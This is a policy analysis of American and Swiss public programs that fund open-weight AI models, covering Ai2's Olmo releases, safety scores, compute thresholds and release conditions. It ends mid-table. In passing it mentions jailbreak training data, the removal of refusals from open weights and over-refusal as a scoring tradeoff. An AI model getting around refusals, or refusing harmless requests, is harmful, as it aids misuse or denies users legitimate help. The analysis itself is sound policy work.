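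The 2026 policy makes this difference less important. The White House replaced the list with a test based on what the research could do. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) calls this a "risk-based approach". It can cover a pathogen that nobody had thought to list, but it is harder to apply. Even some scientists who favor tighter rules worry that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026). A rule about "dangerous models" would probably attract the same complaint. The DNA policy avoids some of this problem with a simple threshold of 50 nucleotides. An agency could start with a similarly simple trigger for models, such as training compute, which NTIA accepted as a first filter.

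The agency would also need reviewers, which biology has had decades to develop. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) traces its biosafety guidelines back nearly 50 years and describes three kinds of institutional committee, which oversee biological hazards, human subjects and animals. Compliance with the guidelines is already a condition of NIH awards. Under a draft that was open for comment until October 2026, institutions would also have to give NIH a written assurance that they comply, which NIH would approve for four years at a time, according to its table of changes (NIH, 2026).

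None of these committees decides whether a language model is safe to publish, and few would have the expertise. But the 2026 policy gave agencies just 90 days to set up a new national panel with experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. Agencies could set up a similar panel for AI, and CAISI already evaluates advanced models. NSF could therefore impose a condition despite the lack of reviewers, though it would probably have to start slowly, perhaps with only a few large awards.

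A bigger difference is that an open-weight model is built to be released, while a dangerous virus under study is meant to stay in the laboratory. A review of the virus experiment and its containment therefore deals with much of the risk. Refusing to let a model be released would take away much of what the public paid for, so officials would be under strong pressure to approve it. They could often also cite low marginal risk because similar models are already available, whereas a newly enhanced virus usually has no equivalent in circulation.

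For these reasons, the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research is a poor template for conditions on AI funding. The 2024 procedure fits better because it let most research proceed and stopped specific experiments until someone had reviewed the risks.

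## What Ai2 has released under the award and how it was tested

By early December 2026, Ai2 had released language models, vision models and software agents in connection with OMAI. The largest version of its main language model, Olmo 3, has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models. Ai2 tested Olmo 3 for safety and published the score, but its stated principles do not set a minimum score for release.

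### Which releases the award supported

In April 2026, Ai2's project web page, *NSF OMAI*, listed eight releases and carried a notice crediting NSF award 2413244. A month later, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gave a shorter list of results from research "supported through NSF OMAI".

Ai2 made four more releases between November 30 and December 3, 2026. The overview it posted on the first day did not mention NSF. One of the four was an agent that navigates websites, apparently MolmoWeb2, which is listed among the newest collections on Ai2's *Molmo3* page on Hugging Face.

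| Date given | Release | What it is | Link to OMAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | BAR | Method for training skills separately and merging them | Project page |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters | Project page |
| November 2025 | DR Tulu | Agent that researches long answers | Project page |
| December 2025 | Molmo 2 | Vision models for videos and images | Both lists |
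| December 2025 | Bolmo | Version of Olmo 3 that reads bytes instead of word fragments | Project page |
| January 2026 | Open Coding Agents | Agents that adapt to a particular codebase | Project page |
| March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | 7-billion-parameter language model with a more efficient design | Both lists |
| March 2026 | MolmoPoint | Vision model that points to parts of an image | Both lists |
| November 30, 2026 | Olmicro | Five language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters | None in the overview |
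| December 1, 2026 | DR Tulu 2 | Research agent with 4 billion parameters | None in the overview |
| December 2026 | MolmoWeb2 | Agent that navigates websites | None in the overview |
| December 3, 2026 | Molmo 3 | Vision models with 4 and 8 billion parameters | None in the overview |

It matters which list is right, because NSF's terms apply to work done under the award. If Ai2 put Olmo 3 on the project page only as background, a testing condition in the award might not have covered it. The page dates BAR to the month before NSF announced the award, so either that date is wrong or Ai2 lists some work the award did not pay for.

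Ai2 could not have trained the eight earlier releases on OMAI's own computers, because it did not bring them online until May 2026. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, an older type. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, which Ai2 released on November 20, 2025, so training must have begun by late September. NSF's money may have paid some of the staff by then, but Ai2 had already developed the training recipe on smaller models.

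### A new cluster and a new chief executive

The new cluster uses Nvidia's B300 systems. It is outside Austin, Texas, and Cirrascale Cloud Services manages it, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. In its announcement, Ai2 describes the cluster as designed more for shared use than for "raw scale" and does not give the number of chips.

Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort. Companies usually keep their experiments private, so other labs have to repeat them. Ai2 argues that publishing everything makes each hour of computing more valuable. This is a good reason to publish data and methods, but Ai2 could still hold back the weights for a few weeks to test their safety, and other labs would lose little.

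In March 2026, Ai2 lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and some of its top researchers to Microsoft. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive in May, said that Ai2 remained committed to open models, long-term research and applied work in areas such as environmental science. Ai2 received more money for its applied work in November, when Google gave it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to build an open-source tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

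The change seems to have had little effect on how OMAI is run. Noah Smith was still the project's lead scientist when the cluster opened, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned to lead its research.

None of the collections that Ai2 has added to Hugging Face since December 2025 is called Olmo 4, and its releases of late 2026 are small or specialized. The departures and the wait for the cluster could be reasons for this. Ai2 may also have planned it this way. When the award was announced, Smith told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Ai2 did not believe in "one-size-fits-all" AI and expected customization to matter most in areas such as science.

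### How Ai2 trained Olmo 3 to refuse

Ai2 first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In this second phase, Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning.

About 86,000 of the 2.25 million prompts in the first stage, or 3.8 percent, were for safety. They came from three collections that Ai2 helped create. CoCoNot covers requests a model should not comply with, including ones it is unable to answer. WildGuardMix covers 13 categories of risk. WildJailbreak contains tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

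Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to write the reasoning and answers for these prompts. Olmo 3 therefore learned to handle harmful requests partly from a Chinese model's output, which is odd for a project that supporters of American open models have welcomed. The team filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Ai2 published the data, so outsiders can check all of this.

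The safety examples do not seem to have reduced the model's general ability much. In a small experiment, adding them to a basic training mix raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9, though both coding scores fell slightly.

### Olmo 3's safety scores

Ettinger and colleagues give one overall safety score for each Think model and for several competitors:

| Model | Safety score |
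|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 63.6 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 88.5 |

The first 32B model scored about the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. K2-V2, a fully open model from the research group LLM360, scored highest, so a model can do well on this measure even when its developers publish everything.

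Safety tests of this kind usually measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, and whether it avoids over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) illustrates the difficulty by comparing a question about how to kill the lights in a room with one about how to kill Casey.

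Two models can get the same overall score but differ widely in these behaviors. Suppose the score is the average of a refusal test and an over-refusal test. A model that refuses every harmful request but answers only 38 percent of the harmless ones gets 69, and so does a model that handles 69 percent of each correctly. The first model would frustrate scientists with legitimate questions, and the second would often help people it should refuse.

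The improvement between the two 32B models is hard to interpret for the same reason. To make Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. The safety score rose by 14.8 points, which might mean the model became better at recognizing harmful requests or just more inclined to refuse. In their summary of the gains, Ettinger and colleagues mention math, reasoning and following instructions, and write that most other benchmarks barely changed. The extra training was probably not meant to fix a safety problem. The model was still improving when Ai2 ran out of computing power and had to stop.

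Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement dates the improved version to December 12, 2025, about three weeks after the first. If Ai2 had required a minimum score of 80, it could not have released the first 32B Think model but could have released the second. After a short delay, the first version anyone could download would have been the safer one. Because Ai2 released the older version, people can keep using it.

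### The versions without safeguards

A minimum refusal score would do little to stop determined misuse, because Ai2 also publishes its base models and the checkpoints it saves during training. Someone who wants a model that does not refuse can start from a version that has not been through the safety training described above. Ai2 also releases models called RL-Zero, which it trained directly from the base model on math, coding and instruction following.

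The most useful risk test for a fully open model would measure what the base model can do after someone has trained it for a harmful task. Bengio and colleagues recommend this test for open-weight models, and full openness makes it easier for outsiders to run.

Ettinger and colleagues report base-model results for math, code, general and scientific knowledge, and reading, with no safety score. Their main results for the finished Think models include the overall safety score but no separate benchmark for help with biological weapons or hacking, so a reader has to estimate the models' ability to give such help from ordinary tests of science and programming.

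Olmo 3 probably added little risk beyond that of the stronger models people could already download. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 58.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 67.3 for Qwen 3 32B. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 83.5 against Qwen's 90.2. The Olmo 3 base model answered 53.8 percent of questions from medical exams correctly, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B answered 72.3 percent correctly.

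But none of these tests measures how well a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory experiment or break into a network. The comparison could also change as OMAI moves toward models for biology. Olmo 3's training data already included a large collection of scientific papers, which helped it work with long documents.

### Vision models and agents

Ai2's summaries of the other releases focus on performance. In May 2026, Ai2 reported that an 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important benchmarks. In some cases, Olmo Hybrid matched earlier models with about half the training data. Neither the May summary nor the November 30 overview gives safety scores for either model. Technical reports often contain tests that summaries leave out, so the missing scores are weak evidence about what Ai2 tested.

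A funder also learns less from refusal tests when the system is an agent, because an agent can search, browse or run code over many steps, each of which may look harmless. Evaluators would need to give the agent its usual tools and measure what it achieves.

For DR Tulu 2, such a test would have to consider both the agent and DR-Anything, the training software Ai2 released with it. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes an agent with 4 billion parameters that can make up to 150 searches or other tool calls per question. DR-Anything takes a user's collection of documents and a few starting points, such as names or facts, then builds a local search engine, writes practice questions and creates criteria for grading the answers.

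In Ai2's experiments, as few as 100 questions improved an agent's performance on a new research task. Searching the local collection during training cost $17.52, compared with $4,548 for searching the live web. A hospital could use this method to train an agent on medical papers cheaply, but it would presumably work just as well on papers about making pathogens more contagious. An agent that finds and summarizes papers does not give its user laboratory skills, so the added danger might be small. Evaluators could test this by comparing people who use the trained agent with people who use an ordinary search engine.

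Coding agents raise a similar question about hacking, because a tool that can learn an unfamiliar codebase could help the owner fix security flaws or help an intruder find them. Evaluators could test such an agent on a deliberately vulnerable practice network, with and without fine-tuning it for attacks.

Ai2 does not always publish every part of a release at the same time. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) introduced the Molmo 3 models as a family with open weights, data and code. The next day, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) that people could download the weights but that the training code was still to come. When a model needs more testing, Ai2 could instead publish the code and papers first and the weights later.

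### Ai2's case for openness

Ai2's *Research principles* begin with being "open first". Ai2 promises full access to its data, code and research under permissive licenses. It released Molmo 3's weights under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what people use a model for. Ai2's website links to guidelines on responsible use, but the license would give Ai2 little power to enforce rules about harmful uses.

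Ai2 regards safety as an unsolved research problem and argues that openness helps solve it. In 2024, it wrote that researchers who can see only a closed model's answers cannot learn what information the model contains or how it uses its training data. Developers of closed models then fix one bad behavior at a time, and those fixes often fail later. With full access, researchers can trace a problem to its source and try to correct it at any stage of training.

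Ai2 credits independent researchers with using its models to discover unintended behaviors, gaps in medical knowledge and copying from human-written text. Olmicro should help with similar work, because Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints across Olmicro's five models. Researchers could use them to study when a worrying ability first appears and whether it develops gradually.

Most of these benefits would remain if the release were delayed for testing. Researchers need the checkpoints to study how a model developed, but they seldom need them as soon as training ends. Ai2's argument is stronger against permanently restricting a model to a few approved users than against a delay, since nobody can predict who will find the next flaw.

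In 2024 Ai2 announced a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board to review its research, and these could also review model releases. It also planned to work with an outside group, DSRI, on making red teaming more visible. The announcement does not describe when the committee and board review a model or whether they can stop its release. In it, Ai2 also states that there is "no simple safe or unsafe implementation", which is a reasonable view of safety research but makes it harder to set a pass mark.

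Ai2 tested Olmo 3 throughout its development, so it very likely had at least some safety results before the release. Evaluation used 10 to 20 percent of the computing budget while Ai2 developed the second phase of training on the smaller model. The team used benchmark scores to choose among versions, then tried the candidates on informal questions it called a "vibe-test". It left a few benchmarks for the base models until after the release, to make sure it had not tuned the models to do well on them.

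These tests could affect which version Ai2 released. Ai2's published principles did not commit it to withhold a model that did badly, and NSF's standard award terms do not appear to require it to, though Ai2 could still have chosen to withhold one.

### Training compute and the law

Two of the main laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which developers have extra safety duties. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

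The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 1.2 × 10^24 operations for Olmo 3, based on 32 billion parameters and roughly 6 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues describe 5.5 trillion tokens of initial training, two further runs of 100 billion each and a final 100 billion for long documents, a total of 5.8 trillion, but one of their results tables gives 6.2 trillion. The estimate is 1.1 × 10^24 with the lower total and 1.2 × 10^24 with the higher one.

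Training Olmo 3 therefore took between a ninth and an eighth of the computation set as the European threshold, and a little over 1 percent of the Californian one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed the European threshold.

The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning. The extra training for Olmo 3.1 took about 4,700 chip-days, compared with about 40,700 for the initial training, so including it would not bring the model near either threshold.

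Ai2 has not disclosed the size of OMAI's cluster, but the training of one of Ai2's newer models helps estimate how fast the cluster could be. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest Olmicro model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens in about a week using 128 B300 chips. That comes to 8.5 × 10^22 operations, or about 1.2 × 10^22 a day. The OMAI cluster uses the same type of chip, and Ai2 probably trained the model there.

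The table shows how long larger training runs would take at that speed. The second column gives times for 128 chips, the number used for Olmicro, and the third gives times for 1,024, the number Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

| Training compute | 128 chips | 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (2023 federal limit for models of biological sequences) | 8 days | 1 day |
| 1.2 × 10^24 (Olmo 3 32B) | 98 days | 12 days |
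| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 2.2 years | 103 days |
| 10^26 (SB 53) | 22 years | 2.8 years |

These times are probably too short, because they hold only if one training run has the whole cluster to itself and eight times as many chips do eight times as much work. In practice, chips fail, and large clusters lose time passing data between chips. If 82 percent of the computing went to exploratory work, a 103-day run would be part of a project lasting more than a year and a half. Ai2 would need about 10,500 chips to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days.

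None of the Olmo 3 or Olmicro models comes close to triggering the extra duties in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Ai2 could plausibly cross the European threshold before the award ends in 2030. If it did, it would have to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any systemic risks. The AI Act relieves open-source developers of some paperwork but does not exempt them from these duties. Ai2 probably can't reach the Californian threshold unless the cluster is much larger than 1,024 chips. Even if it did, SB 53's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

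European officials can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but they are unlikely to choose one that is weaker than many others. So a duty to test the models OMAI has produced so far for dangerous abilities would have to come from the award or from Ai2.

Compute is a fairly good guide to general ability when developers use the same recipe. Ai2 used the results of the four smaller Olmicro models to predict the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. Compute is a worse guide across different recipes. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B on many reasoning tests with about one-sixth of the training tokens, and so about one-sixth of the compute. This is partly because Olmo 3 was trained on reasoning written by other models. The formula does not count the compute that their developers had already used.

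The relationship is even weaker for specialized models. DR Tulu 2, which has 4 billion parameters, beat a research agent built on Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super by more than 8 points on average. According to 智东西, the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 3 outperformed GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, on 11 of the 13 visual abilities that Ai2 measured. Judging distances in a photograph poses little danger, but a small model trained to design proteins or find software flaws could gain a similar advantage in its own field.

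With 1,024 chips, Ai2 could train a biological model to the 2023 executive order's lower compute threshold for such models in about a day. That is one percent of the compute that the AI Act treats as a sign of systemic risk, and the figure would be the same whether the model designed harmless enzymes or new toxins.

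## Other American public programs that could produce open weights

The Ai2 award pays a laboratory to build open models. Most other public programs in the United States provide computing, data or staff, which could produce open-weight models among other things. None of them appears to require a test for dangerous abilities before weights are published. The Department of Energy (DOE) has the most power to block a model's release, but that power comes from rules about secrecy and access.

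### The National AI Research Resource

In 2020 Congress ordered a study of a shared national computing resource for AI. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including about $2.25 billion for computers, data and software, in rounds of $750 million every two years. The plan included at least one machine that could train models with a trillion parameters. Such a machine would have partly addressed Lambert's later complaint that the NAIRR spreads its computing too thinly to train a leading model.

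Researchers would receive computing credits. Staff would review small requests, worth about $1,000, within two weeks. Expert panels would review larger requests every quarter, applying stricter standards as the amount increased. A safety review could follow the same pattern, since nobody can train a dangerous language model from scratch for $1,000. However, that might be enough to fine-tune one.

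The Task Force wanted NAIRR's operator to evaluate proposals for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people would help write the criteria, hear complaints and give advice on "AI risks and blind spots". The board could have raised biological weapons or hacking in that advice, but the criteria for proposals were about people's rights. The operator would also quarantine datasets that had legal or ethical problems, but the plan had no similar step for finished models.

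It did adopt the Five Safes, a framework for protecting sensitive data, which includes "safe outputs". This means checking what leaves a secure system so that nobody takes out confidential information, not testing models. Such a check could delay the release of a model trained on hospital records, because models can memorize parts of their training data. It would probably not affect a model trained on public chemistry papers.

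Otherwise the plan favored publication. The Task Force wanted products developed with federal funds to be open source, with exceptions for some small businesses and for protected data, but not for dangerous products. It also proposed a public register listing each project's data, methods, expected results and delivery dates. Officials could have learned about a model from the register months before its release, much earlier than from the advance press release that Ai2 owes NSF.

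Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023 to establish the NAIRR in law, and House sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The 2023 bill went further on safety than the Task Force had. It would have required a process for reviewing applications and auditing research for safety, security, privacy and ethics. The operator might have used that process to test models before release, or only to audit them afterward.

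NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and with companies that donated computing and other resources. The first call for projects favored research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Researchers could therefore get computing time to study safety, but this priority did not place a safety condition on the models they publish. The pilot's main duties are to report on the work and to publish as much of it as possible.

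In 2025 NSF invited proposals to run an operations center for a longer-lasting NAIRR. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page still listed the resource as a pilot in fall 2026, so most of the Task Force's plan has yet to be carried out.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE program to speed up science with AI, on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs DOE to combine supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Scientists would use the platform to train foundation models, which others can adapt to particular tasks, and to build agents that automate parts of research. The priority fields include biotechnology and nuclear energy, where a capable model could be very useful and dangerous.

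An executive order cannot provide new money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point to $150 million that Congress had already given DOE for "transformational artificial intelligence models", available through September 2026. The money was for organizing scientific data and creating "self-improving" models for uses such as chip design and new energy technologies.

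The order neither requires DOE to publish the models' weights nor forbids it. DOE must write standard agreements for sharing models and set policies on ownership and licensing. It must also vet outside users, who must follow classification, privacy and export control rules when they use the platform's data, models or computers.

Classification could stop a release outright. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it. If a laboratory trained a model on such information, DOE would have a firm legal basis for keeping the weights private.

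Export rules are a less certain obstacle. They can stop a laboratory from sending controlled technology to a particular foreign institution, but the main federal export regulations generally do not cover technology that is already public. A laboratory would have to determine whether it may publish a model before it could rely on that exception.

DOE also has more direct control over the laboratories that would build its models than NSF has over Ai2. Contractors operate 16 of the 17 national laboratories on DOE's behalf, and DOE can set requirements for how they release software, so it would not need to negotiate conditions with each research team.

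The Department of Energy (DOE) is building some of the infrastructure for testing models. Its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* describes two of the projects it funded: the American Science Cloud, which hosts and distributes models and data, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium. DOE slides from March 2026 list consortium teams for model evaluation, for safety and security, and for AI self-improvement (Department of Energy, 2026).

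According to a Department of Energy (DOE) fact sheet, the models go into a secure repository with a card describing each one, and DOE's team creates tools to test the models' robustness, scientific validity and safety. NSF has not publicly promised anything similar for OMAI. "Safety" could mean many things here, and testers might check whether a model gives bad advice about running a reactor but not whether it helps someone make a toxin. The fact sheet does not set a score that a model must reach before DOE shares it.

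The White House order on the Genesis Mission requires DOE to report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. DOE could mention a dangerous model under any of these headings, but the order does not require it to report misuse or safety tests.

### Starting from security or from openness

Suppose two teams train identical models for designing enzymes, one under OMAI and the other at a national laboratory. The OMAI team is expected to publish its model, and NSF's standard terms don't let the agency delay the release. The laboratory's model starts in a secure repository, and someone must decide to release it, so DOE has a chance to test it first, even without a rule requiring it.

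The DOE reviewers might still ask the wrong questions. They would need to check whether the model contains classified information, falls under export controls or reveals a company's trade secrets. A model could pass all three checks and still help someone make a toxin more stable, since much of the relevant science is in public journals. The same rules could also keep a useful, harmless model from academics because a company contributed some of its training data.

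Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the gap the biology rules leave for privately funded work also exists here. DOE can limit such work while it controls who uses the model, but not once it publishes the weights.

Sokhansanj and Arnold hoped the Genesis Mission would push the government to update its oversight of dangerous research. The White House issued new biosafety rules in July 2026, but their funding ban does not cover most purely computational work. If DOE wants a misuse test for its biological models, it will probably have to write one itself.

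### DOE turns to open weights

DOE soon began working with companies that publish their models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (May 2026) reported that Reflection AI, an American company that wants to build leading open-weight models, would supply models to the national laboratories. The arrangement gives the company an important public customer, which is different from paying it to train and publish a new model.

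On July 22, DOE announced its own open model, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee AI, another American company. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model for scientific research with about a trillion parameters, planned for release later in the year. On August 7, the Department of Energy (2026) launched a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative and invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute. DOE's announcement does not give a budget.

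The division of labor described in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that the public contribution is mainly data and scientists' time. Arcee AI obtains the computing power and trains, evaluates and releases the model. The national laboratories supply scientific material, define realistic tasks, design evaluations and check the results. For example, a scientist might contribute an old Fortran program, logs of several failed runs and a way to check whether the model has modernized the code correctly.

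The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises the weights, a technical report and some public demonstrations, but not all the training data. Genesis-Science-1 may therefore be open-weight without being fully open, as Ai2's models are.

According to Arcee AI, DOE's own materials must pass a release review before anyone uses them to train the model. That should keep out classified files and other protected information. But a model can still gain a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents, because training teaches it to combine them. Reviewing the documents one at a time would not reveal what the finished model can do.

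Outside contributions go through a separate review, for which the Department of Energy (2026) lists five "gates": scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None of these is a test for dangerous abilities, and the finished weights do not have to pass through them.

The Department of Energy promises that people "will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication, and resource use" for Genesis-Science-1. This promise appears in a description of the system that runs the model's tasks, limits the tools it can use, and records what it does. It therefore most likely means that a person must approve before the model publishes a result or uses a lot of computing time, rather than before the weights are released.

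Those controls suit a national laboratory, which can require its staff to use the model only inside the approved system, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them outside that system. DOE acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for such controls and leaves enforcement to whichever institution runs the model. That is reasonable for a hospital or university, but it does not stop a user who wants to cause harm.

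The initiative lets selected outside contributors evaluate the model during development and submit new tests. A biosecurity group could propose one that measures how well the model helps people fix failed experiments with pathogens. DOE might accept it, but could also reject it at the first stage of review because the program is mainly for evaluations of useful scientific work.

The schedule leaves time for a fair number of automated tests, but a laboratory study with volunteers would be difficult. The first contributors of data for the later stages of training had until September 14 to deliver it. If Arcee AI used that data and released the model by the end of 2026, it would have at most 108 days to finish training, test the result and fix any problems.

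A law based on training compute might not require more testing either. Arcee AI's earlier Trinity Large is a "sparse" model, which uses only some of its 400 billion parameters to process each token. If Genesis-Science-1 is also sparse, uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations for its training, about half the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. A model with about thirty times as many parameters as Olmo 3 could therefore fall below that level.

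DOE could refuse to supply data or lend its name to a release it considered unsafe. Whether it could stop Arcee AI from publishing the weights depends on their agreement, which does not appear to be public. Arcee AI arranges the computing and handles the release, so DOE may have less control over this model than over one that a national laboratory trains itself.

The Genesis Mission could also produce models through its smaller projects. The Department of Energy (DOE) announced 18 more awards in October 2026, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). A team that trains a model under one of these awards might publish it or keep it on the platform, depending on the terms DOE sets for that project.

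### NSF's programs of 2026

In May 2026, NSF committed $1.5 billion over the next decade to a program called X-Labs, which pays independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs as they reach agreed milestones. In September, NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and announced two more topics, including one called "From Sequence to Function". That title suggests work on predicting what a stretch of DNA or a protein does, an area where small specialized models can be powerful.

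Milestones could make a release condition much easier to enforce than under OMAI, because NSF could treat a safety test much like a contract deliverable. NSF posted the September opportunity on the government's website for contracts, which suggests it is not using its ordinary grant process. NSF's announcement focuses on scientific breakthroughs, and the program's public material appears to contain no rule on publishing or testing models.

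A larger promise came on July 22, the day Genesis-Science-1 was announced. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told a House committee about the plan. The $5 billion will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and go to research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities.

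The uses that Kovac reports do not include open-weight models. Some of the awards could still produce them, and the datasets could help train them, but it would be wrong to count the $5 billion as funding for open models. Kovac also reported that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, so agencies may have to take some of the money from other scientific work.

At the end of July, NSF invited proposals for regional computing centers. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million in total for roughly ten hubs, each receiving $4 million to $12 million over five years. Universities will lead most of the hubs, with support from states, companies and charities. NSF will pay for technical staff, coordination and teaching, while the partners must pay for the computers, data and software.

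This arrangement could put many of the hubs' models outside NSF's control. If a state buys a cluster and a professor uses it to train a model with help from a technician whose salary NSF pays, NSF's terms would cover the technician's work but might not cover the model. The computers will probably remain outside the federal award, as Nvidia's do under OMAI, because NSF again bars voluntary cost sharing.

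The hubs will receive cooperative agreements with NSF's standard conditions. Reviewers will consider the partners' commitment, the training of staff and students, and whether the computing is adequate. The criteria do not include misuse of models. But each hub must explain how it will govern itself and share out computing time, so the partners could choose to require a safety test for large training runs. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, and NSF had probably not chosen any hubs by early December.

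NSF's "Super Intelligence" focus area is the agency's existing AI page under a new name. President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, directing agencies to use the term. NSF reports investing more than $700 million a year in the field, including the NAIRR pilot, research institutes and training. That spending is not a separate fund for building very powerful models, and the new name does not affect whether researchers must publish or test what they build.

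### State computing programs

New York began funding a shared AI supercomputer in 2024 through Empire AI, a group of public and private universities and research institutes. The state committed up to $275 million, with more than $125 million expected from the members and private donors. The 2025 state budget added $90 million. The computers are at the University at Buffalo, and researchers at the member institutions receive time on them.

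Empire AI's stated purpose is research for the public good. A professor could use it to train a model and publish the weights. The state's announcements do not appear to include a requirement to publish or to test for dangerous abilities, though the universities may have their own rules.

California is planning a similar resource called CalCompute. The legislature included it in SB 53, the 2025 law that sets safety duties for developers of the largest models. A group of academics, labor representatives and technical experts would design a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group has until January 1, 2027, to send the legislature a plan covering costs, governance and how to choose projects.

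SB 53 does not set a budget for CalCompute, and the group's work depends on funding from the legislature. A safety condition would be easiest to add now, before any researcher has a project that relies on the existing rules. California could, for instance, give small projects computing time automatically and require a test plan from anyone who wants to train a large open-weight model. The law's reference to safe AI would support such a rule but does not require it.

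The table compares these programs by the four kinds of condition. "Not found" means that no public document shows whether a program has the condition, so an unpublished agreement could still contain it.

| Program | Duty to publish | Duty to test for dangerous abilities | Duty to report | Power to delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | To the extent possible | Not found | Progress and final reports | Not found |
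| Genesis platform and laboratory models | Not found | Safety tools exist; no duty found | Not found for model builders | Yes, for classified or export-controlled material |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Weights and technical report promised | Not found | Not found | Review of DOE's training material; none found for weights |
| NSF X-Labs | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| NSF regional hubs | Standard NSF terms on data and papers | Not found | Standard project reports | Not found |
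| Empire AI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| CalCompute | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

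## Whether public funders should require safety tests before release

None of the American programs appears to require a test for dangerous abilities before a model's release. Switzerland comes closer with Apertus, a family of fully open language models built with public money. The Apertus team puts each new version through a safety review that can stop its release.

### How the Apertus team tests its models

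Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) as part of the Swiss AI Initiative. The initiative began in December 2023 with over 10 million hours of chip time from CSCS and 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes. The first models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, came out in September 2025. In *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, Ibrahim (2026) reported that the models had more than four million downloads after a year but had weaknesses on key tasks. On July 24, 2026, CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which can also process images and audio.

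In October 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues) described three stages of safety work. The team trained the models to behave safely with ordinary users, ran standard benchmarks, and then did a "blocking manual evaluation", which could stop the release. Xu and colleagues reason that anyone can train away an open model's refusals, so a developer has to find out what the model can do without them. They also think a single danger that is both likely and serious can justify holding a model back, even if the model does well on average.

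The benchmark results were mixed. HarmBench measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, including ones that people have written to get around refusals. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench) | Hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly (WMDP) |
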